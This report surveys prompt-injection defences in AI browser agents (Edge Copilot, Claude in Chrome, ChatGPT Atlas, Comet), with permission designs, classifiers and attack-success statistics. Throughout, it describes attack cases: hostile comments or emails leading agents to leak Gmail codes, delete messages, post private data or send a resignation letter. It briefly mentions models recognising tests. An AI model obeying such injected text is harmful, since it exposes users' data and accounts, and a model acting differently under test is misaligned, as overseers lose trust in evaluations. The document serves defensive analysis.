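Accounts from outside the laboratory are consistent with prompt fatigue. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically.

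Programmers may see hundreds of prompts in a session, far more than someone shopping for headphones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of these seven actions.

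Other participants had a model that approved some actions itself and asked them about ten, including all seven that went too far. This arrangement is the closest to Brave's. Participants allowed 46.1% of those seven actions, so fewer prompts did not make them more careful. Participants who wrote standing rules in advance mostly chose "ask", but then approved 66.8% of the excessive requests they saw. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue, and some of the extra actions seemed helpful. For example, 88.2% of the people who were asked to approve every action let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight.

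A prompt's content may matter as much as its frequency. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, six of them about unsafe requests, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
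| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It was uncertain whether arranging that information helped further, as the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Participants also saw far more unsafe requests than a real user would. The results still support Brave's complaint about missing context, because a prompt that names only a site gives the user very little to judge by. Li and colleagues likewise found that one-time warnings failed, and that warnings worked better when they interrupted the task and were easy to verify.

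If Brave's checker flags a share *q* of harmful actions and the user refuses a share *r* of those, Brave's policy stops a share *qr*. Asking about every action stops a share *s*, the refusal rate of someone who sees prompts constantly. Brave's policy does better when *qr* is greater than *s*. With Anthropic's figures of 17% for *r* and 5% for *s*, the checker would need to flag only about 30% of harmful actions. In Yan's study, the model flagged all seven excessive actions, but *r* was about 54% and *s* about 60%, so asking selectively did slightly worse.

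With site approvals, browser code can keep the agent off any site the user has not approved, even if a page has misled the model. Brave's published design describes no such limit on ordinary sites. Once the agent's profile contains a webmail login, the checking model has to detect that a task such as searching for headphones does not require opening the inbox.

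## Microsoft Edge: approved sites and disabled functions

In October 2025, Microsoft released a preview of Actions in Edge, which let its Copilot assistant act only on approved sites. Edge also turned off several ordinary browser functions while Copilot was in control. Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) explains that a model that cannot reach sensitive data or take dangerous actions can do less harm when an attack succeeds. The preview is the clearest published example of least privilege in an AI browser, though Microsoft has since relaxed parts of it.

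### The list of approved sites

In Balanced Mode, the default setting, the agent could use sites that Microsoft had chosen, and the user could approve others. In Strict Mode, the agent had to ask the user about every site, including those Microsoft had chosen.

An approved list is most useful against new sites, such as a fake parts shop that a fraudster set up this morning. The list keeps the agent out from the start because nobody has added the shop to it, an approach Saltzer and Schroeder called fail-safe defaults. Edge's SmartScreen service also blocks known scams, phishing pages and malware, and the agent cannot click past its warnings. Microsoft can block a newly confirmed scam for all Edge users within minutes, and can update a separate list of sites that are unsafe for Copilot within hours, but somebody has to identify the shop as a fraud first.

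However, the list doesn't change with the task. A user whose dishwasher won't drain might ask Copilot to diagnose the fault and order a part, which requires visiting a repair forum and a shop's website. If the approved list also includes the user's webmail, it won't stop the agent from opening the mailbox during this task. Chrome's lists for each task would normally leave the mailbox out. Edge's list is broader, but no model chooses its entries, and the agent can extend it only by getting the user to approve another site.

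### The functions Edge disabled

The value of the disabled functions is clearest if a hostile post on the repair forum has taken complete control of the model.

The hijacked agent could not use saved form data, including passwords. Without this rule, it could open a form on an attacker's site and have Edge fill in the user's home address, even if the model had never been given the address.

Other restrictions kept the harm inside the browser. Edge blocked downloads, so the agent could not save malware to the user's disk. The agent could not open the file or folder picker, so it could not upload the user's tax return to the forum. It also could not launch other programs. Without this restriction, the agent could follow a link that opens a mail or video-calling app and pass the attacker's text to software outside Edge's control.

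The agent also could not open Edge's settings or use any control outside the web page. Otherwise, it might have switched off SmartScreen or Strict Mode. Edge also disabled right-click menus, which normally offer another way to save files.

The agent could not grant a site's request to use the camera, so a hostile page could not use the agent to start watching the user. Edge also muted the agent's tabs by default, which would silence a scam page that plays an alarm to frighten the user into phoning a number.

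These rules work no matter how badly the page has misled the model. But the agent still has to click and type on approved sites to do any work. In the dishwasher example, a misled agent could still order the wrong part or post on the forum in the user's name.

### The checks that depend on a model

Edge also uses trained models to detect attacks. Azure Prompt Shields, a Microsoft service, checks whether content from a site is malicious, much as Chrome's page classifier does. In the relevance check, a second model checks whether the agent has drifted from the user's task. If it seems to have drifted, Copilot asks the user whether to continue. Copilot also asks for permission when it detects a sensitive context, such as email, banking or health.

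If the agent left the dishwasher forum for the user's webmail, the user could stop it by refusing at either of these questions. That judgement can be hard. In Microsoft's own example of the relevance check, Edge warns that en.wikipedia.org "might not be related to this action" and lets the user continue or cancel. Few users would see a reason to refuse Wikipedia, and repeated questions like this could cause the fatigue that Brave wants to avoid.

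Microsoft was still testing two more techniques. One was Spotlighting, which it credits to Kiciman and colleagues at Microsoft Research and which Google also uses in Chrome. In one version, a developer replaces the spaces between a page's words with an unusual character and tells the model never to follow instructions in text marked that way. The model can still read the page and learn which pump fits the dishwasher, but it can still follow instructions on the page too. Marking is harder when the agent works from screenshots, as Copilot does, because an image has no space characters for the code to replace.

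The other technique, Task Tracker, which Microsoft credits to Paverd and colleagues, uses a language model's activations, the large sets of numbers that represent text as the model reads it. Task Tracker compares the activations before and after the model reads outside content. A page about pumps should add facts without changing the model's task, but a successful prompt injection should give the model a new task, and a detector checks the activations for that difference.

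Task Tracker examines how a page affects the model instead of how the page is worded, so it might still catch a reworded attack. But it would probably miss a forum post that recommends the wrong pump, since the agent would still be trying to repair the dishwasher. It can also raise false alarms, which Microsoft said it was working to reduce.

Microsoft promised to report how well both techniques worked. Its 2026 help pages for consumers and businesses mention neither technique, so they don't show whether either is now part of the product.

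### The consumer version in 2026

In May 2026, Microsoft retired Copilot Mode, its separate mode for testing AI features, and built many of those features into the ordinary browser, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Retires ‘Copilot Mode’ as Edge Gets Built-In AI Tools*. The consumer agent is now called Browse with Copilot, and Microsoft has been releasing it to Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers in the United States.

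Microsoft still bars the agent from using autofill data and saved passwords, and the agent cannot use the browser's wallet. Microsoft also tightened the rule on site permissions. In the preview, the agent could not grant a site access to the camera. Now, according to Microsoft, Edge also suspends the permissions a user has already granted to a site while Copilot is clicking, searching or scrolling there. Those permissions still apply if Copilot only opens the page.

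The limits on sites may have become looser. Microsoft's consumer help page describes block lists for high-risk sites, such as gambling and adult content, and settings that control how much access Copilot has on particular sites. It does not say whether the agent still starts with a list of approved sites. If the agent now starts with a block list, it could visit the fraudster's new shop until somebody reported the site. Copilot may still ask about a site that seems unrelated to the task, but that check depends on a model.

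The help page also says that Copilot can use the user's cookies. This makes the ban on saved passwords less protective, because a hijacked agent doesn't need the password to a mailbox where the user is already signed in. Microsoft suggests deleting all cookies first or starting with a new browser profile. Brave creates a separate profile automatically, whereas Edge leaves this to the user.

Copilot can also read other tabs in the same window. If a user leaves a payslip open while asking about the dishwasher repair, Copilot can read private information it doesn't need. Microsoft advises people not to use the feature for banking, medical records or highly confidential data, and to start with sites they trust.

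### Lists set by administrators

In the business version, administrators choose the approved sites. Microsoft's *Edge for Business presents* (November 2025) set out this plan and recommended starting with a short list. A short list leaves a hijacked agent fewer ways to carry data between the employee's accounts.

Microsoft's *New in Edge for Business* (2026) announced a limited preview of the feature in May, and in early December it was still available only to companies that had opted in. If an administrator leaves the main setting unchanged, employees can turn the feature on themselves, but Microsoft says it has no effect while the list of allowed sites is empty. The default is therefore fail-safe if an administrator forgets to configure the feature.

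Administrators can easily undo the restriction to approved sites. Microsoft's *Configure browsing with Copilot* describes a switch that allows a ready-made list of common work sites. Microsoft's *Browsing with Copilot Blocked URLs* explains that an administrator can also enter an asterisk to allow every site and then name the exceptions. The company then has a block list, with the same weakness against new sites.

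The rules can distinguish sites by scheme, subdomain or port, which are roughly the parts of an origin. An administrator therefore cannot use these parts to allow a software supplier's manuals and block its customer forum if both are published under the same host name. Barth's example of student pages at a university has the same problem.

Companies can also restrict what the agent does with their data. Purview, Microsoft's data-protection service, still enforces a company's rules on copying and pasting sensitive data while Copilot browses. These rules may not be enough on their own, because a model that has read a customer's account number can type it without using the clipboard. Blocking Copilot from reading the page is a stronger protection, but the company has to identify its sensitive pages first. Microsoft says that Copilot in Edge cannot access the content of a page protected this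 way, so the model cannot leak it.

Copilot also needs the employee's input to sign in and to save or submit the final result. This requirement covers more than a list of dangerous actions would, since the employee should see any form before Copilot sends it. Microsoft does not explain how Copilot recognises the final step, which can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary click on many websites.

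### Copilot Cowork

Microsoft also offers businesses a second agent, Copilot Cowork, which uses Edge with fewer restrictions. When an employee gives it a task, such as filing an expense report, Cowork decides when it needs a website. It works in a hidden tab with the employee's cookies and logins. Microsoft says Cowork has the same access to sites as the employee, "no more and no less".

This falls short of least privilege, although Microsoft presents it as a reassurance. An employee may be able to open the payroll system, the customer database and a personal mailbox, while the expense report needs only one site. Cowork follows a company's existing web filters and data rules, but companies wrote many of those rules for people. Microsoft's instructions for Cowork mention no separate list of sites for the agent. A company could therefore limit Browse with Copilot to five sites and still let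 Cowork use any site the employee can open.

Cowork has its own permission prompts for sites and particular actions, and it shows an approval card before it submits personal data or changes something. Companies have to turn on its browser access, and Brink's *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork in Microsoft Edge on Windows 11* describes a policy that lets an administrator force the feature on or off for everyone. Cowork's hidden tab makes the agent harder to watch, although the experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that few people would notice an attack anyway.

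By August 2026, Microsoft had made Cowork's browser automation generally available. Microsoft suggests using it, for example, to download the latest invoice from a supplier's billing portal, a task the October 2025 preview would have blocked. The versions compare as follows.

| Version | Sites the agent can use | Saved passwords | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview, October 2025 | Microsoft's list, plus sites the user approves | Unavailable | Blocked |
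| Browse with Copilot, consumer | Microsoft blocks some categories; user settings limit others | Unavailable | Not stated |
| Browse with Copilot, business | The administrator's list | Unavailable | Not stated |
| Copilot Cowork | Sites open to the employee, with permission | User takes over to log in | Allowed in Microsoft's example |

In November 2026, Microsoft added Cowork to Edge's sidebar. Mynavi News' *Microsoft EdgeにAIエージェントの新機能、複数サイトにまたがる作業を自動化* (2026) reports that Microsoft also began a preview in which administrators can require agents, including those from other companies, to browse through Edge for Business. Each agent works in its own window and has its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's sign-in system.

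Giving an agent its own identity could help investigators tell its actions from an employee's, but it does little to limit those actions while the agent keeps the employee's access rights. Microsoft's *The enterprise browser for secure AI at work* still describes central oversight of browser agents as a vision.

### An attack within an approved site

The hardest case for these designs is an attack that stays within an approved site. For example, the dishwasher's owner might be signed in to the repair forum and have arranged by private message to collect a second-hand pump. The messages include the owner's address and the hours when the house is empty. A stranger's post could trick the agent into copying the messages into a public reply.

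All three of Willison's conditions for data theft are met on this one site. The post supplies the hostile content, the messages supply the private data, and the reply box provides a way to send it out. The list of approved sites permits every step, and the attack needs none of the disabled functions. The relevance check may not help either, because the agent hasn't gone to an unrelated site. Prompt Shields might recognise the post as an attack, but an adaptive attacker can keep rewriting it.

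The remaining protection is the pause before the agent posts the reply. In the business version, Copilot should ask before any final submission. For the consumer version, Microsoft lists purchases, bookings, emails and deleting calendar events as examples of actions that need the user's attention, but not forum replies.

An administrator can reduce this risk by considering who can add content to a site before approving it. An expense system that only employees can write in is safer to approve than a help desk that turns customers' emails into tickets, even though the company runs both.

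## Claude in Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas: training the model to resist

Google, Brave and Microsoft use code to limit what a misled agent can reach. Anthropic and OpenAI also set some such limits, but they depend more on training the model to recognise an attack and ignore it. Anthropic's agent, Claude in Chrome, is an extension that works in the user's everyday browser with their existing logins. OpenAI's was the agent mode of ChatGPT Atlas, a browser it launched in October 2025 and has since discontinued.

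### Permissions and approvals in Claude in Chrome

Anthropic began with a pilot for 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes permissions as the first line of defence. Users could grant or revoke access to each site, and the agent asked for permission before high-risk actions such as publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Anthropic also blocked some categories of site, including financial services. An experimental "autonomous mode" skipped many of these requests but kept some safeguards for the most sensitive actions.

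A parent might ask Claude to copy a swimming club's training times into an online calendar. The task needs only the club's site and the calendar. If the parent grants access only to those, a hostile comment on the club's page should not be able to send the agent to the parent's webmail. The comment could still lead the agent to share the family calendar with a stranger, because the task requires calendar access. Preventing that would require the agent to check with the parent or the model to detect the attack.

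Anthropic now lets a model make more of the approval decisions in Claude in Chrome, which is available on every paid plan. The extension's newer side panel defaults to "Automatically approve", a mode in which a classifier screens each action and the agent stops only when something looks unsafe. Users can switch to "Manually approve". The extension skips its own site check when the classifier has approved an action, so the list of permitted sites is a weaker boundary in automatic mode.

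According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude in Chrome still cannot open adult or known piracy sites, though it can now open financial sites with the user's permission. Companies can restrict it to a list of approved sites. For organisations that have turned on Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law, the extension is off by default, and an administrator must turn it on and then allow some sites before it can open any. The password manager 1Password can also fill in its users' logins directly, so that the model never receives the password.

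Anthropic still advises against using the extension to manage money, medical information, legal documents or sensitive company accounts. It recommends a separate browser profile without access to such accounts.

### Reinforcement learning on simulated attacks

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and developers reward the behaviour they want, which makes it more likely. Anthropic plants prompt injections in simulated web pages and rewards Claude for identifying them and refusing to comply, even when the text sounds official or urgent. A model trained this way should copy the swimming times and ignore the comment.

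Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a library of attacks gathered from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to train later models and classifiers.

This kind of resistance can help where a rule about sites cannot. The comment and the training times come from the same origin, but a model that interprets the page's content can distinguish a timetable from a stranger's instruction. Nobody can confirm by inspecting the trained model that it will always do so, so Anthropic has to rely on tests. The model may also learn to recognise the attacks in the library without learning to resist new ones.

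### Scanning pages and screening actions

Anthropic therefore adds classifiers on both sides of the model. Before the model acts on a page, detectors called probes scan the content for likely attacks. Anthropic trains the probes on the model's activations, the same kind of data that Microsoft's Task Tracker uses. When a probe finds a likely attack, the software warns Claude to be suspicious of the content and to check with the user if necessary. The model still chooses what to do next, so an attack can succeed even after a probe detects it.

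The action classifier runs just before the agent clicks, types or opens a new site. It compares the proposed action with the user's request, using the same mechanism as the automatic mode in Claude Code. Sharing the calendar is not part of copying training times, so the classifier should block it. Like Chrome's critic, it may miss false information, such as wrong training times, because the parent did ask the agent to add events to the calendar.

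In Claude Code, Anthropic removes files and web pages from what the checking model sees. In the browser, the checking model can see the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy. The screenshot helps the model judge a click, because the click's position alone doesn't show which button is there. It also exposes the model to whatever the attacker has written on the page, a risk that Chrome's critic avoids by seeing only metadata. Anthropic argues that an attacker has to defeat the probes and the action classifier independently, since the probes examine incoming data and the classifier examines outgoing actions. That argument is less convincing because the same hostile page can reach both.

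### Anthropic's test results

For the pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios, all in autonomous mode, so the results mostly exclude the protection a careful user might add. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, a malicious email caused the agent to delete the user's messages without asking. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". The safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero on a small set of four browser-specific attack types, including attacks through parts of a page that people don't see.

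In November 2025, Anthropic used an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques already known to work, with 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded with no safeguards, 7.6% with the earlier safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. With the improved safeguards, the rates for the three other models tested were between 1.9% and 2.4%, so most of the gain came from the safeguards rather than the choice of model. The 1.4% is the success rate per attack the model encountered, so an attacker with 100 attempts could have had a higher chance of succeeding at least once.

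By May 2026, this automated test had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic hired professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, to discover new attacks in more complex pages. The new test had 129 environments, with 10 attempts in each. Attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. At least one attempt succeeded in 62.8% of the environments without safeguards and in 3.9% with them.

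Those results are for Opus 4.8 with "thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. Thinking made this model easier to mislead. With thinking off, the model followed 17.8% of the attacks without safeguards and none with them. The safeguards helped some models much less. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with thinking on, still followed 23.6% of the attacks when the safeguards were running.

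Anthropic's support page gives a much lower attack success rate, less than 0.08% for the current configuration, in a passage about Opus 4.8. That figure comes from internal tests that, like the November test, combine known techniques. The page does not give the number of attempts. The system card's 0.5% comes from newer attacks, which probably explains much of the gap.

When Anthropic announced the extension's general release, no attack from the older test succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without the probes and classifiers. Anthropic retired that test and reported results from a harder one. Without safeguards, Opus 5 followed 3.8% of the attacks that reached it. With safeguards, it followed none and Fable 5 followed 0.3%.

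The system card for Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the current Fable 5.2, describes a test with 110 environments and 10 attack attempts in each. Anthropic ran the models in Claude Cowork, its general work agent, which now also runs the Chrome extension's side panel on most plans. The attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards and in none with the probes and action classifier.

| Test | Model | Attacks | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
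|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot version | 123 cases from 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Known techniques, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8, thinking on | New attacks, 129 environments, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Support page | Opus 4.8 | Known techniques, number of attempts not given | Not given | Under 0.08% |
| General release | Opus 5 | Stronger attacks from professionals | 3.8% | 0% |
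| Fable 5.1 system card | Fable 5.1 | Attacks found against Opus 4.7, 110 environments, 10 attempts each | 2.64% | 0% |

Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 reached an older model. Anthropic's products run separate classifiers that stop Fable from answering requests related to hacking or dangerous biology, and pass those requests to an earlier Claude model. Of the 29 successful attacks, 21 involved this fallback, including 20 that worked against Opus 4.8. About 11% of all attempts (121) fell back to Opus 4.8, and roughly one in six of those succeeded. Fewer than one in a hundred succeeded when Fable handled the whole attempt itself.

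Passing blocked cybersecurity requests to a fallback model seems to have made prompt injection easier, though the attacks that triggered the fallback may have been unusually strong. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still passes these requests to Opus 4.8. It blocks about 60% fewer of them than Fable 5.1 did, which should make the fallback rarer.

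### Why the figures do not form a trend

Anthropic replaced its test attacks with stronger ones as its models learned to resist the old ones. The test changed more than Claude did, although the rates without safeguards, when listed by date, seem to show Claude improving after the pilot, becoming far worse in May 2026 and then recovering.

Opus 4.5 shows how much this matters, because Anthropic ran it on both the November 2025 test and the harder test from the general release. Without safeguards, its attack success rate was 8.0% on the first and 17.6% on the second. The effectiveness of the safeguards fell much more sharply. In November, the improved safeguards stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The harder test used techniques that were new to the classifiers, and the strongest safeguards from November reduced the rate only from 17.6% to 16.7%.

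Anthropic also changed other conditions between the two tests. Thinking was off in the November test and on in the later one. The model that graded the November results was no longer available, so Anthropic used a stronger grader and had people review the successful attacks, which removed some false alarms. These changes could account for part of the rise from 8.0% to 17.6%.

The tests also count attacks differently. The rate for Opus 4.8 covers only the attacks the model saw, since an agent that takes a different route through a site may never see the hostile text. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose environments where the model always saw it. Opus 5 has two published rates for the share of attacks it followed, 3.8% in the release announcement and 2.09% in the Fable 5.1 card, where Anthropic had it think for longer.

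Comparisons within one test are more reliable. On the same attacks, the rate fell from 17.6% for Opus 4.5 to 3.8% for the newer Opus 5. But a more powerful model is not always more resistant. Sonnet 5, a smaller model, followed only 0.28% of the attacks in the Fable 5.1 test.

But the red-teamers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on later models. An attacker targeting Fable 5.1 directly might find weaknesses that these attacks missed. Models also increasingly recognise tests. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

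### A small failure rate over many attempts

If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the success rate per attempt. This gives the following chances for four of Anthropic's rates with safeguards.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
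| 1.4% | 13% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.08% | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |

Anthropic's own results show how far real attempts can depart from this assumption. With a success rate of 2.64% and 10 attempts per environment, the formula predicts at least one success in about 26 of the 110 environments in the Fable 5.1 test. Attacks succeeded in only 10 environments, where 29 of the 100 attempts worked. All 1,000 attempts in the other environments failed.

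An attacker with one of the failing attacks could therefore repeat it many times without success. With one of the others, which succeeds in 29% of attempts, the attacker would have a 64% chance of succeeding within three attempts. The 2.64% average describes neither case. Whether the attacker has found a working attack matters far more, and an adaptive attacker keeps searching until they find one.

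The expected number of victims is the same whether the agents' failures are independent or all have the same cause. If 100,000 agents read a page with an attack that works on 0.08% of them, about 80 will be misled on average.

A result of zero also does not rule out risk. If 2.7% of environments like those in the Fable 5.1 test were vulnerable, a random sample of 110 would still include no vulnerable ones about one time in 20. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on a result of zero across 129 scenarios. That is a strong result against the attacks tested, but weak evidence about attacks nobody has tried.

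In a coding test in the Fable 5.1 card, a better attacker succeeded far more often. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for Anthropic, ran two versions of its automated attacker on the same 40 tasks. Against Opus 5 without probes, the older version succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts, and the newer version, which had trained longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%. With probes on, the rates fell to 0.39% for the older version and 18.21% for the newer one.

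These figures are not estimates for browsing, and Anthropic regards the newer test as a stress test because the attacker had trained on the same tasks it then attacked. Still, the same Opus 5 model that had seemed fairly safe failed almost every time in the newer test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic cites in its system cards, found more generally that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against prompt injection.

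### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI tried to find such attacks before anyone else did. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to attack Atlas's agent. The model was rewarded when the agent carried out the harmful task. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning because many serious attacks succeed only after a long series of steps, so the outcome may not be clear until the end.

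The attacker could also test an attack in a simulator before settling on a final version. The simulator returned the actions the agent would take along with its full reasoning, which showed why an attempt had failed. The attacker then revised the attack and tried again, several times if necessary. OpenAI does not show outsiders the agent's full reasoning, so its own attacker had an advantage over them.

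OpenAI then trained new versions of the agent against the attacker, concentrating on the attacks that still worked. It had already released one of these versions to all Atlas users when it described the process. The company also used records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions it gives the model and other safeguards outside the model. It planned to use imitations of attacks seen in real use in the same way.

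In OpenAI's main example, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent treated a stranger's email in the inbox as an instruction from the user, and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply. Before describing the attack publicly, OpenAI used it to strengthen Atlas.

The attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. But OpenAI's post does not report how many attacks it found or how far the retraining lowered the attack success rate. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection only through connectors, which link the model to other services. That test used known attacks and produced a single score, so the card has no browser rate to compare with Anthropic's.

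OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and says that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It hopes to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive, until people can trust the agent as they would a capable colleague who understands security. The comparison with a colleague is imperfect because an attack that works on one copy of a model will probably work on many others, whereas people may not all fall for the same scam.

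Some security researchers doubt that this approach is enough. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, who thinks automated attackers can catch obvious failures but "don't change the underlying dynamic". Eriksen wants clearer limits on what an agent may do and whose instructions it should follow. OpenAI's results suggest an automated attacker can find more than obvious failures, but Eriksen's main point still stands because the retrained model still receives the user's request and the stranger's email as a single stretch of text.

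### Logged-out mode and approvals

Atlas had some limits that did not depend on the model's judgement. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) said the agent could not download files, install extensions, run code in the browser, or reach the user's other apps or files. These limits kept an attack from spreading to the rest of the computer. Microsoft disabled similar functions in Edge.

Users could also run the agent in logged-out mode, without access to their accounts on websites. This gave much the same protection as Brave's separate profile, but Atlas users had to choose the mode themselves. OpenAI recommended it whenever a task didn't need an account, and otherwise suggested signing in only to the sites the task required.

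Neither suggestion would have prevented the resignation letter. The agent needed access to the mailbox to write an out-of-office reply, and that same access let it find the hostile message and send the letter.

Asking the user for approval might have prevented it. OpenAI designed its agents to ask for confirmation before certain important actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. On some sensitive sites, such as bank sites, the agent also paused to make sure the user was watching. A user who expected an out-of-office reply would probably have noticed a resignation letter, though OpenAI does not mention in its account whether the agent asked for confirmation. An attack that changed one line in an otherwise expected email would be much harder to notice.

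OpenAI also advised users to give narrow instructions, because a broad request to deal with the inbox makes it easier for hostile text to influence the agent. The advice is sensible, but the request in the resignation example was already narrow. A specific request helps most when something outside the model enforces its limits, as Chrome tries to do with its lists of origins.

### What replaced Atlas

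OpenAI planned to announce the end of Atlas on 9 July 2026 and scheduled the browser to stop working on 9 August. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directs users to the ChatGPT desktop app, which has its own browser, and to a ChatGPT extension for Chrome.

Atlas's replacement can do more than Atlas could. OpenAI lists downloads and support for account logins among its improvements, and says the desktop app can also work with the user's local files and apps. Atlas's agent could not download anything or access local files. The help page about the move does not mention logged-out mode. Where the new agent can use both the user's accounts and files, a successful prompt injection could do more damage than in Atlas, which makes the model's trained resistance more important.

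## Perplexity's Comet: scanning pages before the agent reads them

Perplexity's best-documented defence for its browser, Comet, is BrowseSafe, a separate model that scans outside content and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, rely heavily on training the acting model to resist attacks. Anthropic's probes do a similar job to BrowseSafe, but Perplexity has published the BrowseSafe model, its design and its test data, so outsiders can check how well it works. Perplexity released these in November 2025, after two outside teams had shown that asking Comet to summarise a page could expose the user's private data.

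### The audit before launch

Perplexity hired the security company Trail of Bits to test Comet before its release. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes the audit, which was under way in April 2025. The testers divided the system into two zones: the user's computer, which holds the cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which run the agent. They then examined the tools that move data between these zones, such as those that fetch pages or search the browsing history.

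They found four techniques for misleading the assistant and built five working attacks from them. In each attack, the user asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled, and the assistant sent the contents of the user's Gmail to the attacker's server. Depending on the technique, the assistant mistook the page's text for guidance on summarising, a security check, a system message or a request from the user.

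One attack worked only because of accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the assistant recognised the text as fraudulent. In its audit, Trail of Bits showed that these attacks were possible but did not measure how often they worked.

Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Trail of Bits advised developers to give agents only the access they need and not to assume that training or content filters would stop a determined attacker.

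### Brave's finding and the repairs

Comet launched on 9 July 2025 for subscribers to a $200-a-month plan, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. On 25 July, Brave reported that a comment on a Reddit post could let an attacker take over a user's Perplexity account. When the user asked for a summary of the post, the assistant treated the comment as the user's instructions and disclosed the user's email address and a one-time login code from their Gmail.

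In the audit, the attacker controlled the whole page, whereas Brave's attack needed only a comment on someone else's site. A user could not have avoided it by staying on reputable sites. Brave traced the flaw to Comet passing page text to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request.

Perplexity introduced its first fix on 27 July, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. The flaw appeared to be fixed by 13 August, and Brave published its findings a week later. Further tests then showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again. Brave did not say in its timeline what the fixes changed.

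Perplexity's head of communications said the August vulnerability "is fixed." In October, after Brave had found that Comet could also be attacked through screenshots, Perplexity's security team called prompt injection "an unsolved problem across the industry," PPC Land reports.

### How BrowseSafe works

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes the scanner that Perplexity developed with researchers at Purdue University. Suppose a user asks Comet to summarise a long forum thread about a coastal walk.

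The agent calls a tool to read the thread. Developers have marked as untrusted every tool that can return outside content, including those that read email, calendar events and uploaded files. Calling a marked tool triggers a scan, whatever the page contains. Before the scan, code removes any summaries or notes that an AI model has added to the tool's output, because the page may already have influenced them.

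A classifier then checks the raw content, usually in less than a second. The team made it by training Qwen3-30B, an open model, to detect prompt injection. The system splits threads that are too long into pieces, scans the pieces in parallel and blocks the whole thread if the classifier flags any of them.

This rule is cautious, but it has drawbacks. If each harmless piece had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a thread of ten pieces would have about a 10% chance. The classifier can also miss an attack whose parts fall in different pieces, a problem Zhang and colleagues leave to future research. A visitor who posts an obvious attack could also stop Comet from reading the thread.

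Zhang and colleagues propose sending uncertain cases to a larger, slower model with stronger reasoning. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* explains that Perplexity then uses borderline cases to retrain the system. If the larger model lets an uncertain page through, BrowseSafe could also tighten any checks on the agent's later actions, though the team had not tested this.

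When the system blocks the thread, it gives the agent a placeholder that reports the block but leaves out the hostile text. The agent therefore cannot be misled by that text or reveal details that would help the attacker improve it.

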